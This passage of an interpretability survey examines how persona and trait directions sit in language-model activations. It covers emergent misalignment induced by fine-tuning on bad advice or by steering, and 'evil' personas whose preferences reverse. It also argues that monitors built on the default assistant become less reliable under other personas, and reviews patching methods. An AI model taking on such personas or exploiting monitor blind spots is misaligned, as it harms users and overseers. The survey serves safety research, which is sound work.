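However, the random value is an easy baseline to exceed. The topic contrasts, which have nothing to do with recklessness, overlap at 582 times that value. Either topic framings also have a fairly constant location, or the procedure itself produces some overlap, for example because all the prompts have a similar form. A shuffling test did find more overlap for persona than for topic (p = 0.002), but the difference between 0.513 for persona and 0.455 for topic is much smaller than the 657-fold difference between persona and the random value.

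Style overlaps more because it varies little between domains, so comparing the cores is more relevant. Before seeing the results, Nadaf decided to count the persona core as distinct only if its overlap with the style core was below 0.30. The overlap was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The two cores still aren't independent, because random cores would overlap by only 0.0016.

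That 82% may overstate how much the persona and style cores differ. An overlap of 0.182 between cores of eight directions is equivalent to sharing about one and a half directions (8 × 0.182 = 1.46). The measure counts all eight equally, but the persona differences are concentrated in a few. Nadaf's figures for effective rank imply that, within each domain, the leading direction alone accounts for 43–50% of the squared length of these differences. If the shared directions are also the leading persona directions, style could make up much more than 18% of the difference between a reckless and a careful writer. Weighting each direction by the size of the difference along it would show whether it does.

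Nadaf also reports that the persona core captures 89–94% of each domain's subspace. The baseline for this figure is about 50%, because the core was built from those same subspaces. Four unrelated rank-4 subspaces have 16 directions between them, so a core made of any eight of those directions captures half of each subspace on average. It would be fairer to build the core from three domains and test it on the fourth.

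Another limitation is that each domain's subspace pools 24 layers, so it mostly reflects directions that persist through many layers, and a direction that matters at only one layer contributes little. The overlap is therefore evidence of a shared place in the residual stream as a whole, not in any particular layer. For the interventions, Nadaf extracted separate subspaces at layers 18, 24 and 30.

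### Removing and adding the subspace

Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice caused emergent misalignment. Nadaf tested whether this misalignment depended on the persona subspace, which was taken from the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Another language model judged the answers, and only coherent ones could count as misaligned.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
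| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no edit; 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it only while an already fine-tuned model answers | 17.7% | 27.9% with no edit; 28.2% with a random subspace removed |
| Stop the weight updates from writing along it | 26.6% | 26.7% with no restriction |
| Add its leading direction to the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0% with a random direction |

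In the first experiment, Nadaf switched the edit off before testing, so the 0% reflects what the model had learned rather than an edit to its answers. Misalignment also fell from 25.9% to 0% in a model fine-tuned on dangerous sports advice, so the same subspace mattered for harmful training in two domains.

The subspace also partly overlaps with the direction towards the default assistant, with an average cosine similarity of 0.565. Removing the subspace might therefore have eliminated misalignment by disturbing the assistant persona in general. Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking the assistant component out of the subspace, and misalignment was still zero.

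In the last experiment in the table, Nadaf used only the leading direction at each of the three layers. The largest added vector that left answers coherent was 30% as long as a typical activation. One direction per layer was enough to induce misalignment, even though the subspace has rank 4.

The intervention had a major drawback, because the model no longer showed the reckless behaviour it had been trained on. That behaviour appeared in 90% of the unedited model's answers to financial questions, and in none when the subspace was absent during training. Nadaf notes that this isn't an independent result, because both measures use the same alignment score. Anything that makes the model much more aligned overall will lower both. The experiment therefore can't show whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to portray a bad character.

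The random control is also weaker than it looks, because four random directions contain on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, much less than the persona subspace does. The control rules out that removing any four directions would work, but removing others that contain a large share of the squared length might have had a similar effect. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace.

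Restricting the weight updates may have failed because the existing weights already write along the persona directions. Fine-tuning could then increase the persona signal by changing the inputs to those weights.

Three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning failed too. The first tried to separate the model's general disposition from its ability to portray a bad author, but the edit reduced the portrayal more than the disposition. The second subtracted the persona component from the weight changes, but this was only 0.3% of the total change. The third removed the persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream. Adding the persona direction to this edited model induced misalignment at the same dose as before. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. The third attempt is the most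 informative about location because the contrast reappeared in the same place.

Nadaf also examined three versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The three versions' activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same form. The similarity was between 0.84 and 0.94 at each of 24 layers, so it is better evidence than the pooled overlap for a constant direction within a layer.

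Behaviour also carried over between domains. Financial training raised the log-probability of misaligned medical answers, relative to aligned ones, by 51 natural-log units, and medical training raised that of misaligned financial answers by 11. Results from the first fine-tuning update were less clear. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code presented as teaching material, but ordinary chat data pushed it further than either.

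All of this comes from one independent researcher and one model, which was trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) partially replicated the results in Qwen2.5 models of other sizes. They found that removing a model's persona direction reduced the misalignment caused by bad medical advice from 21% to 10%.

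However, when they steered a model away from the direction during training, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Nadaf points out that steering differs from removal. Removal sets the component along the direction to zero, while steering pushes it far below zero, and training may then overcompensate. So even when a persona's location is known, an edit there may not have the intended effect.

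### The same trait in different characters

Nadaf varied the subject but kept the same two kinds of writer. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, varied the character instead. Trait vectors are usually extracted from a model in its default assistant role. The researchers extracted them again while the model played other personas, and found that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. They also corresponded to differences in how steering changed behaviour and how well probes worked. A monitor built for the default assistant might therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from that role, which is when monitoring matters most.

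The vector can change even when the model represents the trait the same way, because it also depends on what the two prompts make the model do. A model playing a judge who is told to be assertive might interrupt a lawyer, while a model playing a pirate might threaten someone. The judge's vector would then include legal language and the pirate's would include violence, even if assertiveness itself had one fixed direction. Giving every character the same text to process, as Nadaf did, would remove much of this difference.

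Evidence from neurons has a similar problem. Wei and colleagues found that the neurons associated with a trait vary across 30 topics. But the vectors they compared record how often each neuron is active, not how much the trait changes that frequency. A neuron that responds to cooking but not politics would make the vectors for those topics differ even if the trait had the same effect on both.

Their steering results suggest that a trait's location shifts only modestly across topics. For each new question, their method finds the most similar topics and adjusts the neurons selected for them. It scored an average of 9.59 out of 10 for trait expression, compared with 9.43 for NPTI, which uses the same neurons for every topic. On a second test designed to cover many situations, the scores were 9.26 and 9.09. On the first test, openness improved most over NPTI, from 8.50 to 9.63, while agreeableness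 fell from 9.64 to 9.36. If traits used completely different neurons for each topic, a fixed set should have done much worse. But most scores were close to the maximum, which limits how large a difference the tests could show.

*From Representations to Behaviors* provides evidence for a more stable location. The researchers selected a sparse autoencoder feature for each Big Five trait, then steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B along that feature's direction as the model gave advice in a separate, varied set of situations. Steering could both strengthen and weaken each trait in the advice. A fixed direction can therefore control a trait in many contexts, even if the best direction differs slightly between them.

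### A preference direction that personas share

Personas can share a direction but differ in which tasks fall at each end of it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents how much a model favours a task. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which task in each pair to complete. They calculated a score for each task from these choices, then fitted a linear probe to predict the score from the activation vector at the end of the request.

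The probe predicted preferences across topics. In Gemma, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the scores of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the researchers trained it on 13 topics and tested it on a fourteenth. In Qwen, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. The probe's direction was less stable. When the researchers left out one of the five sources of tasks and refitted the probe, the new direction's cosine similarity with the original was between 0.71 and 0.96. They also found several perpendicular directions that predict preferences, so good predictions on new topics don't establish that a preference has a single location.

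The more demanding test used a probe trained only on the default assistant. Under an "evil" persona, the model's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, its predictions for the evil persona should have had about the same correlation with that persona's actual preferences, but the correlation was +0.24. In all pairings of the seven personas tested, a probe trained on one persona predicted the other's preferences better than expected from the similarity between their preferences.

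The researchers also compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same subjects. The probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average under the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model still scored them 1.01 points lower, so the wording alone didn't produce the reversal.

Steering gave stronger evidence of sharing. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose between two tasks, adding the assistant's preference vector to the first task's tokens and subtracting it from the second's. Across six personas, Gemma chose the first task about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% when the signs were reversed. In open-ended answers, the same vector seemed to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian.

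The vector seems to represent something like "what the current character favours". Its direction is the same for the assistant and the evil persona, but harmful tasks move from one side to the other. This resembles Beckmann and Butlin's explanation of why answers switched sides along Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction. A monitor that treats a high reading as a sign of harmless intentions would therefore be wrong under the evil persona.

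How much the personas share is less certain. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences, and each probe was somewhat biased towards the persona it came from. In Qwen, steering didn't work, and there was essentially no transfer in either direction between the default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared" in its conference abstract, but the revised paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the numbers better.

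### How a direction can turn inside a fixed subspace

A trait vector could change with the character and still be consistent with Nadaf's shared subspace. Suppose assertiveness has two parts, a firm tone along direction a and a willingness to disagree along a perpendicular direction b. The difference between assertive and unassertive answers is 3a + b when the model plays a teacher and a + 3b when it plays a pirate. Noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

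The cosine similarity between the two persona vectors is

(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ (√10 × √10) = 0.6.

They differ, but both lie entirely in the plane of a and b, so comparing the two characters' planes would give an overlap of 1 and not detect the rotation within the plane.

Because the vector turns from one character to another, a monitor built on one character's vector is less accurate on another's answers. Along its own vector, each character's assertive answers are √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations from its unassertive ones, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies 94% of answers correctly. Along the teacher's vector, the pirate's assertive and unassertive answers are 1.9 standard deviations apart, and accuracy falls to 83%, even with a new cut-off for the pirate. Monitoring the whole plane, with a different mix of a and b for each character, would restore accuracy to 94%.

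This differs from the context dependence that Gilg and colleagues found. Their direction stays useful, but interpreting a reading requires knowing which character is active. If the direction itself rotates, one has to extract a new vector or track the whole subspace.

The existing studies don't show that Nadaf's subspace contains the vectors that change with the character. To find out whether a trait such as assertiveness has a fixed subspace, researchers could build a subspace from all but one character and test it on the character left out, as described earlier for topics.

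### Persona geometry after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could change where a persona is located in activation space, or it could shift the model's activations towards a persona whose location stays the same. Researchers can compare the original and fine-tuned models' activations coordinate by coordinate, because the fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights.

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B to write insecure code and measured how its average activations changed. They compared this change with a persona direction that runs from aligned to misaligned answers.

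| Training method | Cosine similarity between the change and the persona direction |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 |

LoRA's rank is the number of independent directions it can use to change each weight matrix. Models trained on insecure code with low-rank LoRA moved towards the misaligned persona and sometimes gave misaligned answers. Full fine-tuning on the same data moved the model slightly away from the persona and caused almost no broad misalignment. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved it away by a similar amount, so that shift had little to do with the insecure code. Even at rank 1, only about 3% of the change's squared length (0.17²) lies along the persona direction, although a small component can still have a large effect on behaviour.

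In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked whether harmful training also reduces the variety among personas. They gave Qwen3-235B prompts for 1,000 characters and recorded the activation vector at each prompt's last token. They calculated the participation ratio of the variances among these vectors, which estimates how many directions the characters effectively differ along. Shifting all the vectors equally or scaling them by the same factor doesn't change this ratio.

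In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 3.5% lower after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop from insecure code was only about half a percentage point. Each condition had a single training run, so the final-layer difference could partly be due to chance.

The ratio can fall without any loss of distinctions between characters. If characters vary equally along 100 directions, the ratio is 100. Raising the variance along one of them from 1 to 4 lowers the ratio to 92 without changing the other 99. One coordinate with larger values in the last layer could therefore produce a drop as large as the one observed. Repeating the analysis after z-scoring would help rule that out.

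The behavioural results do suggest that characters became less nuanced. Costa and Vicente had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different characters. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Across four model families, the differences between characters' mean answers also grew by an average of 70%. Characters can differ more even when there are fewer effective directions, because the participation ratio measures how variation is distributed across directions, not its total size.

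Neither the ratio nor the questionnaires show whether the personas stayed in the same subspace. One would test this by using principal angles to compare the leading persona directions before and after training.

### What can be compared between models?

Persona vectors can be compared directly between models that share pretraining, but a high cosine similarity can overstate how much they agree. Drake and Eberstadt extracted the misaligned-persona direction from a base model and from its instruction-tuned version. The cosine similarity was about 0.80 in the raw activations but only 0.31 after whitening, so much of the raw similarity came from a few directions along which the activations vary most.

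The direction had a small effect in a related model. Adding it to a checkpoint that shared only pretraining with its source made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

Two directions can have similar effects without being close together. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour through training. Nadaf notes that vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model, though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. That is far above chance, but only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the final one.

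For models trained separately, whose coordinates don't correspond, researchers can compare similarities within each model, as Lu and colleagues did, or fit a rotation that translates one model's vectors into the other's space. Let each row of X be a concept's vector in the first model, and the same row of Y its vector in the second. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the matrix R that minimises

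‖XR − Y‖

while preserving all distances and angles. If UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, the solution is R = UVᵀ.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three requirements: the spaces must have the same number of dimensions, a linear map must relate them, and researchers must know which vectors correspond. Projecting into the smaller space can relax the first requirement.

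The rotation R is evidence that two models agree only if it also predicts vectors that weren't used to fit it. A close fit on the vectors used to find R is not enough. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so some rotation will map 100 of them almost exactly onto any other 100.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) applies this test to 171 emotions. The researchers divided the emotions into five groups and predicted each group's vectors with a map fitted to the other four. The median cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.97. They also changed the topic and the model together, building one model's vectors from stories on 50 topics and the other's from stories on 50 different topics. All 32 of these comparisons met their criterion for successful prediction.

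Translated vectors can also control behaviour. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translated steering vectors from another model's space into a Llama model's. Procrustes worked better than the other translation methods tested, and the translated vectors kept much of the effect of the Llama model's own vectors.

A persona study could use the controls from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares each translated concept with the receiving model's own vector, a random direction, and a translation fitted to wrongly matched concepts. The mismatched translation is especially useful because it still sends vectors into the part of the space that concepts occupy. If it steered as well as the correct translation, the vector's exact location within that region wouldn't matter.

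Lu and colleagues' 240 traits would be enough to try this with personas. One could fit the rotation on 200 traits and test whether it predicts the vectors of the other 40 in a second model. Success would mean that traits have the same positions relative to each other in both models. It wouldn't be evidence that a persona occupies a fixed set of coordinates, because the rotation can turn ten coordinates in one model into a mix of thousands in the other.

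## Do interventions show that the model uses the located subspace?

A direction can predict a persona on new topics, and even in a second model, without affecting what the model writes. This is because later layers respond to only some directions in the residual stream, whereas a classifier can use any difference in the activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes a pretrained model in which moral framing is easy to decode but has no measurable effect on the model's moral verdicts. The framing direction is nearly orthogonal to the direction that determines those verdicts.

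Researchers test whether the model uses a subspace by changing the activations in it and observing the output. This gives stronger evidence than decoding, but an intervention can make the model use a subspace that it doesn't normally use.

### Ablation, steering and patching

*Ablation* removes the projection UUᵀh onto the subspace from each activation vector h, or replaces that projection with its average. If the persona then weakens, this suggests that the model needs the subspace. But setting activations to zero can also do unrelated damage. Sun and colleagues found such damage when they zeroed a few huge values in Llama 2 7B that the model needed only as constants. An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the same information may be available elsewhere.

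*Steering*, as with persona vectors, shows that the model can respond to a direction. But the researcher chooses the size of the change, which may be larger than any difference that arises in normal use.

*Activation patching* takes the size of the change from the model itself. The model processes a base input and a source input, for example the same question put to a careful and to a reckless character. Part of the source's state then replaces the same part of the base's state:

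h_patched = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

For a coordinate set, this intervention copies the chosen entries of h_source into h_base. For a single direction u, it adds (u·(h_source − h_base))u to h_base. If U spans the whole space, the result is h_source.

Patching can distinguish hypotheses that decoding can't. In the 101-coordinate example, suppose later layers respond only to the reading along u. Patching either u alone or the entire vector from persona A into persona B then moves that reading by 4 on average. Patching the ten "best" coordinates moves it by only 10 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.4, although those ten identify the persona 74% of the time. If the persona occupied those ten coordinates, patching them would have the full effect.

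### Learning which subspace to patch

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns U from the model's output, starting from a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the carried digit in addition as an example. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, copying only the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32, because 0 + 7 carries nothing.

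The search has four steps:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of directions k, and start with k random perpendicular directions.
2. Patch the subspace they span for many pairs of inputs, and compare each output with the answer that the hypothesis predicts.
3. Adjust the directions to make the predicted answers more likely, while keeping them perpendicular.
4. Test the result on new pairs. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

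For a persona, the predicted answer would be the source character's answer. A persona vector captures only how activations differ between characters, whereas DAS finds a subspace that changes the model's output. But because step 3 rewards any subspace that changes the output, DAS can find one the model doesn't normally use.

### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a subspace can arise. For example, two inputs might differ by 2 along a direction a, which the output ignores. The output depends on a perpendicular direction b, but both inputs have the same value along b. Patching the whole state therefore leaves the value along b unchanged and doesn't affect the output.

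Now patch along the diagonal v = (a + b)/√2. The inputs differ by 2a, whose component along v is 2/√2 = √2, so the patch adds

√2 × (a + b)/√2 = a + b.

The reading along b has moved by 1, and the output changes. The inputs differed along a direction that does not affect the output, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected. The change in output came from a direction along which the inputs did not differ, which they call dormant.

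They found this pattern in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary" using the order of the names. They used DAS to find a direction for name order in the neurons of a feedforward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream after that block. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

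| What the patch replaces | Feedforward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its ignored part | 14% | 128% |

Intervening on the learned direction among the block's neurons had a large effect, although intervening on their whole state had none. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that does not affect the block's output. The architecture makes such directions easy to find because the block's 3,072 neurons write to 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the output. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

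The residual-stream direction passed the same test. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the attention heads using name order are most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, through which all information at a token must pass, and testing a subspace's role with more than its effect on the output.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects directions that are plainly correct. Their example is a small network from the original paper, which copies its input x into a hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃. The third hidden unit carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should be a faithful direction. But this direction also has a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and when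 Wu and colleagues patched only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), just 20% of the effect was left.

That figure depends on scaling. If one first rescales the remainder to length one, patching along it has the full effect. The same is true of the illusory direction in this network, which keeps 40% of the effect without rescaling. Removing the ignored part therefore doesn't reveal that this direction is illusory, with or without rescaling.

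Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The feedforward direction that scored 47% changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce the answer it was trained to produce.

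They argue more broadly that these effects are real properties of the network, and that well-supported cases would reveal latent causal structure. This view is reasonable if the question is what a network could do. But locating a persona requires knowing what the network does on ordinary inputs. If replacing the whole state at a place leaves the output unchanged, the model sends no net persona signal through that place on those inputs, whatever we call the direction that can create such a signal.

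### When a part does more than the whole

In the residual stream, too, the learned direction had a larger effect (141%) than the whole state that contains it (124%). Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this happens and when to expect it.

Let Δ = h_source − h_base, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate. The score is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. To first order, that is, ignoring curvature, patching along a unit direction d changes it by

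e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

Adding up these effects over a complete set of perpendicular directions gives w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching part of the state can therefore have a larger effect than patching all of it only if patching the rest would move the output the opposite way. In the example with a and b, patching the first diagonal moves b by 1 and patching the second, (a − b)/√2, moves it by −1, so patching the whole state has an effect of 0.

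Patching a direction often moves the state in ways the input never does, and the illusion is an extreme case. Suppose the input changes the state by Δ = (1, 0) and the output depends on the state through w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by 1, as does patching only along Δ. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect only because patching it also moves the state along the second coordinate, which the input never changes, so it isn't a purer representation of the variable.

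If all pairs share one output direction, at an angle θ to the average change in the state, the largest possible effect of a single direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured θ just before the output, in tasks with two possible answers, and found a median of 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the best direction has about 3.3 times the effect of the whole.

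The size of a learned direction's effect depends on its training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the target answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared-error loss whose target is T, the effect of replacing the entire input, across 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Patching the whole state just before the output has exactly this effect. With cross-entropy, the effect of DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median was 1.6 to 3.0 times T, depending on the model. With squared error and the same starting directions, the median distance from T was 3%.

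At earlier layers, the researchers tested six small models at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 16,489 of them (90%), patching the subspace found by DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. At 4,300 combinations, patching the DAS subspace had an effect, but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also patched another region that might hold the same information. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T.

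Much of the excess at these layers comes from changes in attention weights. A learned direction can make later tokens attend more to the patched token, even where copying the whole state would not. Holding all attention weights at their values from the base run removed 58% of the total excess, but reduced the effect of the whole-state patches by only 10%.

At earlier layers, changing the objective works only with the right target. A squared-error objective with T as the target still overshot the whole-state effect, because a single place often accounts for only part of T. When the target was the whole-state effect measured at the same place, the result was close to that effect. So the objective produces most of the excess. But this isn't a new way to locate a variable, because one has to measure the whole-state effect first, and many different directions can match it.

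On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS scored a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps two token positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this, the scores for differences of averages and linear probes rose to about the whole-state level, while DAS stayed above it in all 19. In another study, a direction for sentiment had scored 109.8% at a site where the whole state scores exactly 100%. A re-run gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, so the direction may not outscore the whole state.

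Persona vectors are less prone to this problem because researchers don't train them to maximise an effect. If a persona always changes the state along one line, patching along the difference of averages has, to first order, the same effect as patching the whole state. This holds for patching, but steering with a large coefficient can still push the model further than any real difference between personas would.

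### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for reporting the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the sentence, and report an interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is above one, attribute the excess to the training objective.
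3. If the whole state has no clear effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of this check on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most rows use a film review whose writer calls the movie "sweet" and says they "cherished" it, and the last row uses a sentence about a doctor. Effects are in multiples of T.

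| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Just before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 seems to matter more than "sweet" at layer 8 when judged by the learned direction alone, but less when judged by whole-state effects.

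The check measures only the size of an effect, so a wrong direction can pass it. It can also miss variables that the model spreads over many tokens, because it patches at most two regions of a sentence at once. This is a serious limitation for personas, since a long description may establish one before the model generates any text. The experiments used base models, mostly on grammar, sentiment and factual tasks, and none involved a persona.

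### What benchmark rankings measure

Benchmarks could show whether coordinates, principal components, sparse autoencoder features or learned directions best locate a variable. *RAVEL* (2024) tests this with facts about entities such as cities. Patching the "country" feature from Tokyo into Paris should make Llama 2 7B place Paris in Japan but still give its correct latitude. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

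| Method | New entities | New prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Selected coordinates, also trained to preserve other facts | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS, also trained to preserve other facts | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Coordinates do surprisingly well here, but the comparison favours them because *RAVEL* selected them by training on the results of patches, while it selected principal components and autoencoder features with a linear classifier. *MIB* made the comparison fairer by training on patches to select all three. DAS again came first, and neither principal components nor autoencoder features generally did better than coordinates.

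That tie doesn't show that coordinates are natural units. In *RAVEL*, the selected sets ranged from about 1% to half of the available dimensions, and the larger sets could capture a direction spread across the layer. Ruling this out would require the rotation control described earlier.

DAS's lead is also hard to interpret because these benchmarks mostly count correct answers, which can hide an excess effect or turn it into a higher score. Tanyel and Ayvaz found both in their own tasks. Just before the output, DAS was significantly more accurate than the whole state in about half of the cases where its effect exceeded T. Where both got every pair right, accuracy didn't show the excess. Coordinate selection can also exceed the whole state's effect by leaving out coordinates that push the output back.

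In *RAVEL*, copying the whole state doesn't give a fair upper limit for the combined score, because it changes every fact about the city. Since a patch must preserve the other facts, the score also penalises some indiscriminate patches. The high scores for DAS are therefore evidence that it can change one fact selectively, but not that the model normally uses the same subspace.

More flexible methods make this harder to judge. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that extended *MIB*, warns that nonlinear transformations of the activations may be expressive enough to locate almost anything. A higher score from such a method should also be compared with the score for the whole state.

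### Patching persona prompts

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) applied patching to personas. Poonia and Jain gave small Llama and Qwen models multiple-choice questions along with an identity, such as "good student" or "Asian student". For each of ten pairs of identities, they took the questions that the model answered correctly under the first identity and wrongly under the second. They then copied the output of one component at a time from the first run into the second.

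In Llama 3.2 1B, the first three feedforward blocks and the attention blocks in layers 9 to 11 mattered most. Patching the first feedforward block at the identity word alone had almost the same effect as patching it at every token. Poonia and Jain conclude that early feedforward blocks build a representation of the persona, which attention in the middle layers then uses.

The early result is better evidence of where persona information enters the model than of where it stays, because the two prompts differ in a single word and replacing an early state at that word is close to replacing the word itself. Describing the student in negative rather than positive terms also lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.27 percentage points on average, so the selected questions were probably near ties, where a small change could switch the model's answer. Since the patches replaced the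 full output of a block or attention head, they can't show whether the persona occupied particular coordinates, one direction or a larger subspace.

### Adding a persona to a task

Eric Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, asked whether a persona and a task make separate contributions to the residual stream. For each combination, Xu recorded activations for four prompts: a neutral one, one with only the persona, one with only the task, and one with both. Subtracting the neutral activation h₀ gives a persona part Δ_X and a task part Δ_Y. If the two simply add up, the activation for the full prompt should be close to

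h₀ + Δ_X + Δ_Y.

Xu replaced the real activation with this sum at the last token of the prompt and measured how much the predictions for the next ten tokens changed. In Gemma 2 2B, the median divergence (0 means identical predictions) was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10 and 0.37 at layer 14, so the sum was a good substitute in the early layers but a poorer one later.

This isn't strong evidence that the persona part matters at that position. In a second test, Xu searched 24 longer answers for words typical of each persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer.

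| Condition | Answers with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no change | 16 of 24 |
| Sum of persona and task parts | 14 of 24 |
| Persona part subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona part did no more harm than keeping it in the sum. Xu's explanation is that the model keeps attending to the persona description as it writes, so changing one position has little effect.

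The reverse experiment supports this. Xu removed the description and inserted the real activation from the full persona prompt at the last token in layer 14. This reduced the divergence from the persona's answers only from 3.05 to 2.64. Inserting the sum of the two parts instead reduced it only to 2.84, and inserting the sum in up to nine layers did not help more.

These experiments replaced a whole activation vector, so they don't test a subspace either, but they provide the reference that Tanyel and Ayvaz ask for. Replacing the entire state at that token closed only about 13% of the gap. If DAS found a direction there that fully produced the persona, the model wouldn't normally produce most of that effect through that token. A persona can be easy to decode at the last token of a prompt even when the model relies mainly on earlier tokens to express it.

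### Attention heads that write style and persona

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that write persona information to the residual stream. They computed persona vectors for six traits, including evil, humorous and passionate, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors changed direction sharply after one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant. The researchers scored each head in that layer by how much it contributed to the layer's persona vector. The same three heads ranked highest for all six traits, and they named these Style Modulation Heads.

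Ablation gave causal evidence that Qwen needs high-scoring heads to express a persona from a prompt. The researchers prompted the model to express a trait and set the outputs of these heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in two other layers. The trait score fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge remained stable. Removing random heads had no such effect on the trait score. Some of the effect came from heads outside layer 20.

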